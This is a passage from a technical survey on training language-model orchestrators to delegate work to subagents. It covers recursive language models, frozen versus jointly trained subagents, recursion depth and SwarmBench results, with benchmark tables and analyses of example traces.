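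The reward for dividing tasks slightly lowered the score on TextCraft-Synth and added 4.81 points on TextWorld-Sync. The second result is uncertain because full SERA's score on TextWorld-Sync had a standard deviation of 3.48 points across three seeds. The gains were largest on the hardest problems, which fits the idea that good division matters more when subtasks depend on each other.

SERA also reduced calls to the outside judge on TextWorld-Sync from about 148,000 to 36,000. It still needs some outside checks to keep the criteria tied to real success. When the researchers added a reward for criteria that just spread out the marks, the TextCraft-Synth score fell from 74.84% to 65.77%. Both environments are synthetic and all the tests used one small model, so it is unclear how well SERA would work on tasks such as open-ended web research.

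### Frozen or trained subagents?

Frozen subagents give the orchestrator a stable set of workers to learn about. In *E³-Orch*, the orchestrator could choose between a cheap, weaker subagent and an expensive, stronger one. During training, the cheap one's share of calls rose from 59% to 75% on a mathematics benchmark but fell from 55% to 32% on household tasks. The trained orchestrator also kept its lead on every benchmark, without retraining, when the developers replaced the subagents with GPT-5-mini. This is an advantage for a product whose underlying models change often.

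The disadvantage of freezing the subagents is that they can't improve. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, training the subagents helped about as much as training the lead agent, so freezing them would probably have lost much of the gain. The experiment doesn't show whether the subagents adapted to their lead agent or just became better at searching. Pairing the trained lead agent with subagents that had received the same amount of search training separately from it would help distinguish the two.

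Joint training can be unstable. Xu and colleagues found that letting subagents start their own subagents severely destabilised training, so they didn't allow it. Gandhi and colleagues, however, trained trees of subagents up to six levels below the orchestrator. Their separate rewards and level weighting may explain the difference, but they also used different tasks and a fixed depth limit.

Subagents trained jointly with a shared reward can also sit idle, which Zhang calls free-riding, and so can members of a team of peers that share a reward. *From Delegation to Coordination* describes a compromise called LEAD-RL. The final answer still determines the team's reward, but a judge assesses how useful each subagent's report was as evidence, and the trainer uses that assessment to decide whether the subagent receives the team's credit. This could protect the two subagents that were correct in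 the census example, provided the judge can recognise a correct figure.

Whether to train or freeze the subagents therefore depends largely on whether developers can check subtasks. If a program can check them reliably, as in TextCraft-Synth, there is a good case for training the subagents and scoring them separately. If the only check is another model's judgment, freezing the subagents avoids teaching them that model's mistakes. A direct test would train the same orchestrator once with frozen subagents and once with subagents that also learn, using the same amount of computation. The published ablations of these four systems don't include this test.

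### Learning when to stop

Zhang's survey found no method that explicitly trained a model to decide when to stop. *Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which appeared two months later, describes a partial solution. The method trains an orchestrator to choose a set of agent operations, then freezes the orchestrator and trains a separate controller to decide whether the remaining operations are worth running.

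The controller is trained on runs in which every operation is completed for each training question. At each point in a run, the partial result is compared with the final result on both accuracy and delay, and the controller learns to predict the difference. Stopping is easier to study this way than starting a subagent, because a completed run also shows what the system had at each earlier point.

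The controller can only cut short a plan that the orchestrator has already made, and it learns by prediction from recorded runs instead of by trial and reward. The orchestrator in *E³-Orch* chooses between setting another milestone and answering, but its training directly optimises only the milestones and plans, so it can learn when to stop only indirectly, partly through the cost reward. By the end of training it used about 27 steps per task, compared with 36 for a version trained with standard GRPO. The reduction could come from better stopping, shorter plans or both.

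## How does a model learn to call itself from code?

To use 40 subagents, a Kimi K2.5 orchestrator has to write 40 task descriptions and read 40 reports. In a recursive language model (RLM), the orchestrator instead writes a short program that calls the subagents. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) proposed this as a way to handle prompts far longer than a model's context window.

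### The loop

An RLM run has five steps.

1. The harness starts a Python session, stores the whole prompt there as a variable, and adds a function that calls a model.
2. The orchestrator receives only metadata about the prompt: its length, a short opening passage, and how to access the rest.
3. The orchestrator writes code. The code can print part of the prompt, search it for keywords, or cut it into pieces and call a model on each one.
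4. The harness runs the code. It adds the code and a shortened copy of any printed output to the orchestrator's context, and everything else stays in variables.
5. The orchestrator writes more code, and the cycle repeats until the code stores an answer in a variable called Final. The harness returns the contents of that variable.

Suppose a company wants to know how its 2,000 support tickets divide between billing, delivery, faults and other problems. At 100 tokens each, the tickets come to 200,000 tokens. After printing a few of them, the orchestrator might write this:

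```python
counts = Counter()
for i in range(0, 2000, 50):
    batch = tickets[i:i + 50]
    reply = call_model(instructions + "\n".join(batch))
    counts.update(reply.splitlines())
print(counts)
```

The loop makes 40 subcalls, each of which reads about 5,000 tokens and returns 50 labels. The orchestrator then reads four totals. Python counts the labels exactly, which would be hard for a model reading all the tickets at once. But if the subcalls mislabel 3% of the tickets, the totals will include 60 wrong labels. The program also won't detect a missing label if a subcall returns only 49 for its 50 tickets.

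Many coding agents can also run code and start subagents, but these are separate tools, so the agent has to write out each subtask itself. Zhang and colleagues argue that placing the subagent calls inside the code is the most important difference. The number of calls can then grow with the length of the prompt, or with its square if the program compares every pair of items. The final answer can also be longer than the model could write in one go, because the program can assemble it from pieces.

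The number of levels is called the recursion depth. At depth 0 the code can't call a model at all. At depth 1 it can call an ordinary model, which just reads text and replies. At depth 2 each subcall gets its own code environment and can make further calls.

### What prompting achieves

The main experiments in the 2025 paper involved no training. GPT-5 was the orchestrator, the cheaper GPT-5-mini handled the subcalls, and a long system prompt explained the environment. The table compares two recursion depths against two baselines: GPT-5 reading the input directly, and an agent that summarises its context whenever it fills.

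| System | Code questions | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input length in tokens | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 6 to 11 million | 131,000 | 32,000 |
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Summarising agent | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| RLM, depth 0 | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| RLM, depth 1 | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |

In OOLONG, the model gets thousands of short trivia questions and must say, for example, whether more of the answers are places or people. OOLONG-Pairs uses the same kind of data, but the model must list every pair of users whose questions meet certain conditions. GPT-5 scored 0.1 on OOLONG-Pairs by itself, 58.0 at depth 1 and 76.0 at depth 3.

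GPT-5 scored 43.9 with code alone, so most of the improvement up to depth 1 didn't need subcalls. On BrowseComp-Plus, too, nearly all of the gain came from storing the documents in a variable. Subcalls helped most clearly on OOLONG, where code alone did worse than plain GPT-5 and subcalls added 20 points. Code can't classify questions by the kind of answer they have, so without subcalls the orchestrator had to resort to keyword rules.

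On BrowseComp-Plus, a depth-1 run cost $0.99 on average, while having GPT-5-mini read all the documents would have cost between $1.50 and $2.75. On OOLONG, however, the RLM cost about three times as much as GPT-5 alone. A few runs in which the orchestrator struggled to find an answer raised the averages.

These results depend heavily on the prompt. GPT-5's prompt "strongly encouraged" it to use subcalls as much as possible. With nearly the same prompt, Qwen3-Coder, an open model with 480 billion parameters, made thousands of subcalls on basic tasks until the researchers added a warning. On a benchmark of long reasoning problems, GPT-5.2 scored 38.7% alone, 50.6% as an RLM, and 65.6% as an RLM with hints about how to divide the problems. Without the hints, its score on the mathematics problems fell from 26.0% to 5.6%.

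### Learning from recorded runs

The same paper introduced RLM-Qwen3-8B, which Zhang and colleagues describe as the first model trained to work this way. They trained it by imitation rather than reinforcement learning. Qwen3-Coder made 2,250 attempts at 750 long-document tasks, with Qwen3-8B handling its subcalls. The researchers removed attempts that scored zero or ended after one turn, which left about 1,000. They then trained Qwen3-8B to reproduce what Qwen3-Coder had written at each turn.

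In the recordings, the teacher misused the command for submitting an answer in 16% of turns and the command for submitting a variable in 13%. A program corrected these errors before training, which made the resulting model much better.

Training took the equivalent of 48 hours on one H100 chip. Across the four test tasks, all from other domains, the trained model scored a median of 28.3% higher than the untrained Qwen3-8B in the same harness. Its runs were also more than three times faster. Some of the improvement must have come from fewer basic errors with the environment, and the comparison doesn't separate this from better decisions about when to make subcalls.

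### Reinforcement learning on short tasks

A 2026 revision of the paper includes one small reinforcement-learning experiment. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on MRCRv2, a synthetic test in which a model must count similar passages in a long text and reproduce the right one. The training texts were 32,000 to 64,000 tokens long, but the model also improved on texts of up to a million tokens.

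In their November 2026 study, Zhang and colleagues tested this much more widely. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, using GRPO with four attempts per question. The reward was each task's ordinary score. The training loss covered only what the orchestrator wrote, so a subcall that mislabelled a ticket was not corrected directly. But the orchestrator and the subcalls shared the same weights, so training also changed the subcalls, unlike PARL's frozen subagents.

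They compared four arrangements:

- The bare model read the whole text in its context.
- CodeAct had the text in a Python variable but couldn't make subcalls.
- Pi, a coding agent, had the text in a file and could start subagents one request at a time.
- The RLM had the text in a variable and could make subcalls from code, at depth 1.

For Pi, the researchers trained both the orchestrator and the subagents. In one set of experiments, they trained each arrangement on a mixture of six kinds of short task. Each cell below shows the test score before and after this training.

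| Test | Compared with training | Bare model | CodeAct | Pi | RLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRCRv2 | 64 times longer | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.00 → 0.56 | 0.13 → 0.33 | 0.02 → 0.88 |
| GraphWalks | 2 to 8 times longer | 0.08 → 0.08 | 0.14 → 0.84 | 0.17 → 0.12 | 0.30 → 0.98 |
| LongBench Pro | 8 times longer | 0.30 → 0.37 | 0.11 → 0.28 | 0.29 → 0.20 | 0.26 → 0.40 |
| OOLONG | 8 times longer | 0.32 → 0.32 | 0.14 → 0.00 | 0.20 → 0.20 | 0.32 → 0.60 |
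| OOLONG-Pairs | 4 times longer | 0.24 → 0.28 | 0.10 → 0.34 | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.18 → 0.75 |
| Ada-LEval | 16 times longer | 0.28 → 0.36 | 0.16 → 0.32 | 0.06 → 0.10 | 0.24 → 0.46 |
| OOLONG, spam messages | new domain, also longer | 0.32 → 0.36 | 0.36 → 0.04 | 0.26 → 0.46 | 0.36 → 0.56 |
| OBLIQ-Bench, mathematics | new task | 0.22 → 0.23 | 0.15 → 0.14 | 0.02 → 0.06 | 0.12 → 0.30 |
| OBLIQ-Bench, chatbot errors | new task | 0.04 → 0.08 | 0.04 → 0.07 | 0.03 → 0.04 | 0.07 → 0.19 |

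The RLM scored highest on every test after training, although before training it was often no better than the bare model. Failure to learn doesn't explain the bare model's lower scores, because in separate single-task runs it often earned more reward than the other arrangements on the short versions of the tasks.

The task in GraphWalks is to find which points in a network connect to a given point, and a short program can do that for an input of any length. Even without subcalls, CodeAct did well on GraphWalks and fairly well on MRCRv2. On OOLONG, CodeAct's score fell to zero after training, while the RLM's nearly doubled.

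In the experiments on new domains, the researchers also trained the model on one subject and tested it on another. They used OBLIQ-Bench, in which a model ranks documents by a quality that their wording doesn't reveal. After training on writing style, the model had to rank mathematics problems by the reasoning they required, and after training on opinions in tweets, it had to find chatbot conversations containing a particular kind of error. The RLM again improved the most.

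The model learned skills that were fairly specific to each task. An RLM trained only on GraphWalks scored 0.96 on the longer version of that task but 0.15 on MRCRv2, and its score on OOLONG stayed at 0.32. If training had only made the model better at using the harness, the gains should have been more even across tasks.

The prompt is a possible confound, because it included an instruction to act as "an orchestrator, not a solver" and recommended sizes for batches of subcalls. The researchers reran the length experiments without this advice and found much the same pattern, except on MRCRv2, where the model learned a method that overflowed its context on longer texts. So reward could produce most of the behaviour without detailed advice, though the basic prompt still described the functions for making subcalls.

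The results are also uncertain because each configuration had one training run, most tests had only 20 to 50 questions, and the table reports the best checkpoint for each arrangement. Pi also worked under strict limits on turns and subagent calls, and scored zero whenever it reached the turn limit. On LongBench Pro, 54% of its test runs hit that limit before the researchers gave it extra instructions. The limits may partly explain Pi's low scores, but they can't easily explain gaps as large as the one on OOLONG-Pairs.

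### Locally in-distribution

Models tend to do worse on inputs unlike their training data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an RLM can avoid much of this problem because each model call still receives a familiar kind of input, even when the task as a whole is new. They call such a run locally in-distribution. If the company in the earlier example had 16,000 tickets, the orchestrator could write the same program, and each subcall would still receive 50 tickets. Only the number of subcalls would rise, from 40 to 320. A model reading all the tickets directly would receive an input eight times as long.

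The researchers call a subtask "in-distribution" if the model can already do it reliably, even if it hasn't trained on that kind of subtask.

They also express the idea as a lower bound on the reward for new tasks:

test reward ≥ *R* − ε_train − *R* · ε_H − ε_L

*R* is the maximum reward, and ε_train is how far the model fell short of it in training. ε_H measures how much the orchestrator's choice of code changes between the training tasks and the new ones, from 0 for no change to 1 for a complete change. ε_L measures how much the reward for running the same code changes, for example because the new material is harder for the subcalls. If *R* is 1, ε_train is 0.05, ε_H is 0.10 and ε_L is 0.15, the model will average at least 0.70 on the new tasks.

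The bound doesn't show that either change is small in practice, so the researchers looked for evidence that both are. For the orchestrator, they compared the words and code in each test run with those in successful training runs. Their main measure, weighted Jaccard similarity, counts each token in two runs, adds up the smaller counts, and divides by the sum of the larger ones. If one run consists of two "for" tokens and four "print" tokens, and another consists of two "for" tokens and six "print" tokens, the similarity is (2 + 4) / (2 + 6), or 0.75.

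On most tests, arrangements that kept the text outside the orchestrator's context produced runs more similar to successful training runs than the bare model did. Some similarity is inevitable, because runs in the same harness share a lot of routine code. But the RLM's runs on long tasks were also more similar to its runs on short versions of the same task than to its runs on other tasks, which routine code wouldn't explain.

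On OOLONG, where the researchers knew the correct label for every item, the subcalls were about as accurate on the test tasks as on the training tasks.

One of Pi's failures shows why both conditions matter. Its orchestrator repeated a successful training run almost exactly (similarity 0.92) on a file eight times longer. The plan was familiar, but the subagents couldn't carry it out. They returned the same two counts as before, and the answer was wrong.

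This evidence fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the arrangements differed in many ways besides what each call could read. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test on very small models. They trained 6-layer transformers, the type of network used in language models, to evaluate expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit of each result. In this example, doubling 2 gives 4, squaring 4 gives 16, which is reduced to its last digit, 6, and adding 1 gives 7.

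Both models learned from the same worked solutions, which had special markers wherever one calculation called another. The recursive model's context contained only the current subproblem and any answers returned to it, while the other model's contained the complete record. The training solutions were up to 595 tokens long, and the test solutions were longer.

| Length relative to the training limit | Recursive model | Complete record |
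|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 times | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 times | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 times | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 2.5 to 3 times | 95.7% | 6.2% |
| More than 5 times | 76.4% | 9.7% |

Yang and colleagues prove that a model with the complete record can in principle apply the same rule as the recursive model while being only slightly larger. They argue that such a model fails on longer problems because it can also use the record to learn easier rules that happen to work on the training data. To test this, they trained models on problems in which an intermediate value always equalled the final answer, then tested them on problems where this was no longer true. The score of the model with the complete record fell from 100% to 7.0%, and 92.7% of its answers copied the intermediate value. The recursive model, which didn't have access to that value, scored 87.3%.

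The recursive model's accuracy fell most on the longest problems, where some of the subproblems were also longer than any in training. This fits the local explanation, since those calls no longer resembled the ones the model was trained on. The experiment used supervised training on correct solutions, with no reward and no code environment, and the models never had to invent a way to divide the work. The result supports giving each call a narrow context, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning will find a good way to do so.

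### Training with fake subcalls

Training on short tasks helped much less when the test tasks were less similar to the training tasks. Zhang and colleagues tried eight harder benchmarks, including BrowseComp-Plus with its full collection of about 100,000 documents. Reinforcement learning on the six short tasks raised Qwen3-30B-A3B's average score as an RLM from 15.3 to 22.3, which was no better than the 22.6 it scored as a bare model. The stronger Qwen3.8-27B improved only from 46.1 to 48.5.

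They therefore developed surrogate harness training, in which a model practises on synthetic tasks that need the same kind of program as the real ones. For each benchmark, they gave Claude Opus 5.5 some separate example tasks and recordings of earlier RLM runs. Claude proposed a program that could solve the tasks, then built an artificial environment where that program would also work.

For BrowseComp-Plus, the environment is an encyclopedia of about 21,000 pages on fictional people, towns and works. In one question, the orchestrator has to identify a piece of music from clues about its composer's school and birth month. It has to search the pages, follow links between them and check each clue with subcalls.

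The subcalls in this environment are fake. An ordinary program answers them instead of a model, and it can return the relevant facts immediately because the environment already contains the facts on every page. To make the program resemble a real model, the researchers had it ignore documents beyond the eighth in a single call and make errors in roughly 3% to 13% of its judgments, depending on how much text it receives. They used fake subcalls for three of the eight benchmarks. With the finished model, an average practice run on the encyclopedia took 96 seconds, compared with 240 seconds for a run on the real benchmark.

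The researchers made RLM-27B by supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning. An RLM attempted the synthetic tasks with the proposed program as a hint. The researchers kept the runs that passed both the environment's own scoring and a check by GPT-5-mini, then trained Qwen3.8-27B to reproduce them. The final training set had 8,015 recordings of orchestrators and 1,465 of subagents.

They also used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3.8-27B on the same environments without the hints. The last column below counts test questions that share a run of at least 13 words with a training task.

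| Benchmark | Untrained | Reinforcement learning | RLM-27B, by imitation | Questions with shared wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LooGLE-v2 | 51.4 | 60.1 | 82.0 | 197 of 206 |
| CTC-Bench | 19.1 | 20.8 | 39.8 | 535 of 535 |
| ExpertLongBench | 53.1 | 56.4 | 71.2 | 350 of 350 |
| CorpusQA | 48.4 | 58.1 | 61.6 | 81 of 81 |
| OOLONG-Real | 33.3 | 49.5 | 43.2 | 232 of 577 |
| LongReason | 85.3 | 90.7 | 90.1 | 0 of 794 |
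| OBLIQ-Bench, mathematics | 13.5 | 20.0 | 15.2 | 0 of 151 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 64.8 | 67.5 | 64.9 | 0 of 830 |
| Average | 46.1 | 52.9 | 58.5 | |

RLM-27B averages 12.4 points higher than the untrained model, the 26.9% improvement that the researchers report. Reinforcement learning added 6.8 points. It did better than imitation on four of the benchmarks, but imitation gained much more on the others. The comparison doesn't show that imitation is better in general, because only the imitation data came from runs with hints about which program to write.

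The improvement was also uneven, averaging 18.5 points for RLM-27B on the five benchmarks with shared wording and 2.2 on the three without. Shared wording doesn't mean the model had seen the answers, since the documents were different and many benchmarks reuse the same instructions. But every benchmark in the table had its own synthetic version, so these scores don't show how RLM-27B would do on a kind of task nobody had prepared it for.

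RLM-27B made at least one subcall in 97.4% of its runs, compared with 43.2% for the untrained model, and needed about a third as many turns. It also used fewer tokens, 385,000 per run instead of 721,000. All of that reduction was in text the models read. The text they wrote increased from about 15,000 tokens to 65,000, mostly in subcalls. Providers usually charge more for written tokens, so the cost would fall by a smaller percentage than the token count.

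### Does deeper recursion help?

In the 2025 paper's experiments, the benefit of going beyond depth 1 depended on the model and the task. Each cell shows the scores at depths 1, 2 and 3.

| Test | GPT-5 | Qwen3-Coder |
|---|---|---|
| Code questions | 62.0, 66.0, 58.0 | 56.0, 54.0, 44.0 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 91.3, 92.0, 92.0 | 44.7, 68.0, 68.7 |
| OOLONG | 56.0, 56.5, 58.0 | 48.0, 26.0, 32.0 |
| OOLONG-Pairs | 58.0, 65.5, 76.0 | 23.1, 19.0, 21.1 |

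GPT-5 improved substantially only on OOLONG-Pairs. Qwen3-Coder did much better on BrowseComp-Plus but worse on the other three tests. The researchers attribute the lower scores to the model's frequent syntax errors, which deeper recursion spreads to the subcalls.

*Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, March 2026) reached a more negative conclusion after testing DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2 on two tasks. One was finding a single item in a long text, and the other was OOLONG with inputs of up to about 65,000 tokens.

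| Model and test | Alone | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.2, finding one item | 100.0 | 85.0 | 70.0 |
| Kimi K2, finding one item | 100.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| DeepSeek v3.2, OOLONG | 0.0 | 42.1 | 33.7 |
| Kimi K2, OOLONG | 86.6 | 60.0 | 55.0 |

Deeper recursion never helped, and it was very slow. To find one item, DeepSeek needed 3.6 seconds on its own, 89.3 seconds at depth 1 and 344.5 seconds at depth 2. The logs contained subcalls that rechecked the same answers, as well as many format failures, such as returning a line of Python instead of the answer. In one run at depth 2, DeepSeek was asked to find "magic numbers" hidden in the text but listed the magic numbers of nuclear physics instead.

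Wang ran each condition once, on 20 questions, so each drop from depth 1 to depth 2 on OOLONG amounts to only one or two questions. DeepSeek found the answers on OOLONG but scored zero because it explained them at length instead of using the required form. Its apparent gain at depth 1 is therefore weak evidence that recursion helps. The evidence that an RLM can harm performance on easy tasks is stronger, because both models had perfect scores without one.

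The two sets of results are compatible if the value of depth depends on how reliable each call is. Suppose every call has a 1% chance of an error that ruins the final answer. A run with 10 subcalls avoids such errors 90% of the time. If each of those makes 10 more, there are 110 subcalls, and the run avoids such errors only 33% of the time. Good programs can catch some errors, but a model that often breaks the format will probably lose more from an extra level than it gains.

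All of these models were following prompts, so training might change the result. Zhang and colleagues tested this with chains of four tasks, where the model had to solve each task to receive the next. They built the chains from 87 tasks that RLM-27B could usually solve but the untrained Qwen3.8-27B often couldn't. RLM-27B completed 55.2% of the chains when it worked through each one in a single history. When the researchers told it to pass the remaining tasks to a fresh RLM after each answer, it completed 47.2%. After they trained it to do this, it completed 77.5%.

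That training was again imitation, and the researchers had scripted the turns in which the model handed over the remaining tasks, so the model learned to carry out a recursion that people had designed. After the same training, Qwen3.8-27B's completion rate fell from 19.3% to 9.9%, presumably because it still couldn't reliably solve the individual tasks. Recursive Agent Optimization is still the main evidence for reinforcement learning with several levels of recursion.

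## Which calling strategies did training produce?

Traces record each call and what it returned, so they show how a system divided its work, which benchmark scores don't. Developers have published far fewer traces than scores. The most detailed set comes from Zhang and colleagues, whose November 2026 study of recursive language models includes call counts for eight benchmarks and six annotated pairs of runs. Each pair consists of a run from training and a similar run on a test task. The researchers chose the pairs to illustrate particular behaviours, so the pairs show what trained models can do but not how often they do it.

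### Short programs for long inputs

In one pair of runs, the orchestrator had to decide which of two kinds of answer was more common in a list of trivia questions. It wrote nearly the same program for 787 questions in training and 6,374 in the test. The program split the text into questions, sent them to subcalls in groups of 20, counted the labels that came back and compared the totals. The orchestrator used 41 subcalls and eight turns in training, and 321 subcalls but only seven turns in the test.

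The orchestrator used the same plan for both tasks in another pair. In training, it ranked 300 tweets by whether they implicitly accused a Gulf monarchy of playing both sides. In the test, it ranked 300 chatbot conversations by whether the chatbot had presented a role it was playing as its real identity. Both times, it made about one subcall per document to get a relevance score from 1 to 10, then sorted the documents by score. The ranking scored 0.91 out of 1 in training and 0.77 in the test.

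In these examples, the orchestrator made no subcalls when ordinary code was enough. It solved one GraphWalks network task in three turns, using a few lines of text processing. The coding agent Pi also solved one without subagents, by running one search command per step through the network. The same sequence of commands worked on a file 16 times longer.

Pi did much worse when the task required judgement. In one run it had to find pairs of users whose questions met certain conditions. It asked a single subagent to label all 188 questions, received 67 labels, copied them by hand into a Python command and reported four pairs, when the correct answer had 75. In the matching test run, it received 103 labels for 787 questions and reported two pairs out of 980. Zhang and colleagues found that Pi often learned to read a fixed part of the data or to write out long lists by hand, and that these habits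 didn't carry over to longer inputs.

Pi also failed when it repeated a successful training run on a longer file. The original run shows how a bad subcall can earn a full reward. The orchestrator asked a subagent to use a shell command to count the lines labelled "numeric value", and then those labelled "description and abstract concept", but the file contained only unlabelled questions. The subagent reported 12 and 1, perhaps because it had searched for the words themselves. The file had 787 questions in six categories, so those totals should have looked wrong, but the orchestrator accepted them and answered that numeric values were more common, which happened to be true.

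### Training can reduce delegation

Zhang and colleagues counted calls over many runs on the eight harder benchmarks, before and after reinforcement learning on two sets of tasks: the six short ones and the synthetic ones that Claude Opus 5.5 had built.

| Model and training | Runs with a subcall | Subcalls per run | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, before | 49.5% | 697 | 15.3 |
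| After short tasks | 35.8% | 417 | 22.3 |
| After synthetic tasks | 55.9% | 1,031 | 25.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, before | 43.2% | 87 | 46.1 |
| After short tasks | 42.4% | 214 | 48.5 |
| After synthetic tasks | 45.2% | 27 | 52.9 |

All four training runs raised the average score, but two increased the number of subcalls and two reduced it. The researchers attribute the results on the short tasks to the weaker model learning to rely on ordinary code and the stronger one learning to use subcalls more reliably.

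The counts for individual benchmarks only partly support this account of the stronger model. About 97% of its increase in subcalls came from CTC-Bench, where subcalls per run rose from 644 to 1,630 but the score fell slightly, from 19.1 to 18.7. The extra calls there apparently did not help. The account fits OOLONG-Real better, since subcalls per run rose from 7 to 19 and the score rose from 33.3 to 46.6.

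The weaker model's results on LongReason, a test of reasoning over long texts, are some of the best evidence that a model can learn when not to delegate. After training, its subcalls fell from 3.4 per run to almost none, and its score rose from 44.6 to 74.9. It also took 8 turns instead of 21, so part of the gain may have come from getting stuck less often.

Reinforcement learning and imitation produced very different calling strategies on the same synthetic tasks. After reinforcement learning, Qwen3.8-27B still made subcalls in fewer than half of its runs, while RLM-27B, which was trained to imitate runs that followed Claude's programs, made them in nearly all of its runs.

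### Branches, trees and swarms

In Sun and colleagues' context-folding experiments, reinforcement learning increased the number of branches the agent opened, but most of the increase depended on the penalties they had added. On software tasks, the agent opened 3.1 branches per task before training, 3.8 after training with the outcome reward alone, and 5.9 with the penalties as well. On both software and research tasks, the outcome reward alone produced about a quarter of the increase.

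On software tasks, the penalties also shrank the agent's main thread from about 47,000 tokens to 9,000 and raised the share of branches that stayed on their subtask from 47% to 75%. With the outcome reward alone, that share fell to 42%.

In the example runs, the agent divided the work into stages. In one research run, it explored the topic, identified a candidate publication, and searched for evidence that the publication met the conditions. When it couldn't confirm them all, it widened the search and found the right answer. In a coding run, it explored the files, changed the code, and then wrote a test script. Each stage depended on the results of the previous one, so the agent couldn't have run them all at once.

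Gandhi and colleagues found the deepest subagent calls in their crafting game. They trained the model on recipes four to six levels deep, with at most six levels of subagents. On test recipes up to nine levels deep, with a limit of twelve levels of subagents, the model used as many as ten. Making an ingredient is a smaller version of the original task, so the tree of subagents could match the recipe's structure.

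There is much less public evidence about Kimi K2.5's behaviour. Moonshot's graph of rising parallelism shows only an average, not how the orchestrator divided any particular task. *Kimi K2.5* also presents a word cloud of the subagents the orchestrator created during tests as evidence that a varied group of specialists "emerges organically".

A word cloud proves very little about specialisation. Every subagent in those tests ran on the same model, so calling one a fact checker doesn't show that it checks facts better than the others. There is also no word cloud from before training to compare it with, and a model untrained in delegation could probably invent job titles too. A better test would replace the role descriptions with one neutral description, keep the task descriptions the same, and measure whether the swarm's scores fell.

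### Models told to orchestrate

*SwarmBench* (August 2026) tests how models manage subagents that a harness gives them. It has eight tasks with 50 examples each. Three mainly test how a model divides work: competition mathematics, downloading batches of files, and answering questions about many documents. Another three test how it assigns work: reviewing a research paper from several perspectives, finding the cause of a software failure, and a treasure hunt in which two kinds of subagent explore a map. The last two are writing a long survey and filling in a table from the web, where the hard part is combining the results.

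The orchestrator can't use tools or answer the question itself, and the harness hides part of the task's context from it. It chooses a model for each subagent from a fixed pool, using short written descriptions of each model's abilities. This setup isolates the skill of orchestration, but it can't show whether a model would choose to delegate, because the orchestrator has no alternative.

The benchmark's developers tested ten orchestrators, all older than the strongest models of late 2026. The table shows five of them.

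| Orchestrator | Average of eight tasks | Batch download | Web tables | Software failures | Treasure hunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5 | 87.8 | 38.7 | 10.0 | 10.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.5 | 61.5 | 31.7 | 5.5 | 2.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 38.6 | 55.9 | 29.6 | 3.8 | 6.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 32.8 | 36.5 | 12.1 | 8.8 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 25.2 | 21.7 | 11.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Kimi K2.5 ranked ninth of the ten on average, although Moonshot had trained it for this kind of work. It did poorly on downloading files and filling in tables, which both resemble tasks in its training. It did better on the software failures and the treasure hunt, where only GPT-5.4 scored higher.

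K2.5 also ran more subagents at once than any other model, but Gemini 3 Flash saved more time with a moderate number. The developers attribute the difference to how well a model organises parallel work, since running more subagents doesn't finish the task much sooner if they wait for each other or repeat the same work.

These results suggest that a high level of parallelism is not a reliable sign of good delegation. They don't show that Moonshot's training failed, because K2.5 was working in an unfamiliar harness, with other companies' models as subagents and no tools of its own, and there was no version from before the training for comparison. K2.5 may have learned to orchestrate well in Moonshot's harness without learning a more general skill.

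A language model also graded each orchestrator on dividing the task, delegating the parts and combining the results. Combining was consistently the weakest of the three, especially for long surveys and web tables, while mathematics was the hardest task to divide. The orchestrators ranked similarly on these grades and by score, with GPT-5.4 strongest. The weaker models tended to trail the stronger ones by the most when combining several partial reports into one answer.

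Written advice improved orchestration without any change to the weights. The researchers had a model summarise earlier runs into reusable workflows, practical tips and profiles of the available subagents, then gave these to the orchestrator. GPT-5.4's score on software failures rose from 10.0 to 16.4, and its score on long surveys from 48.2 to 54.7. Removing the subagent profiles lowered scores the most. Advice drawn from GPT-5.4's runs also helped four other orchestrators in 14 of 16 comparisons. The earlier runs were on SwarmBench itself, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with its tasks. Even so, written advice can change how a model orchestrates, so a model's calling strategy isn't necessarily a result of training.

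### Do the same patterns recur?

These systems suggest that models learn to delegate in wide but shallow trees, that they divide work by item more than by idea, that subagents return short answers, and that orchestrators rarely check those answers. The traces support some of these generalisations better than others.

**Wide, shallow trees.** Most trained systems have only one level of subagents because their developers allowed only one. Lyu and colleagues describe earlier training as mostly limited to one level, with fixed or restricted subagents. When Gandhi and colleagues allowed more levels, the trees grew deep on a task that was itself deep. Width also varies. The RLM used 321 subcalls on a long list, while Sun and colleagues' parallel agent opened only 2.3 branches at once on research questions. The shape of the trees seems to depend more on the task than on any general preference for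 wide trees, although the evidence for deep ones comes mainly from one synthetic game.

**Division by item** is clearest in the RLM traces, where the orchestrator gave each subcall 20 questions or one document. Tables and collections of documents are easy to divide this way. The folding agent divided its work by stage, and the crafting agents divided theirs by ingredient. No trained orchestrator in these traces, for example, split a problem into competing hypotheses and assigned one to each subagent. The tasks rarely called for this, so its absence is weak evidence that a model couldn't learn to do it.

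Most of the evidence fits a strategy of short returns, in which subcalls send back much less text than they read. In the ranking task, a subcall could answer with a single number. Sun and colleagues describe a folding run in which four branches reduced 107,000 tokens of context to 6,000. Zhang and colleagues' token counts suggest the same pattern, though it isn't universal. After training on the short tasks, Qwen3.8-27B's subcalls read about 3,500 tokens each and wrote about 120. After training on the synthetic tasks, they read about 14,000 and wrote about 1,100, some of which may have been reasoning.

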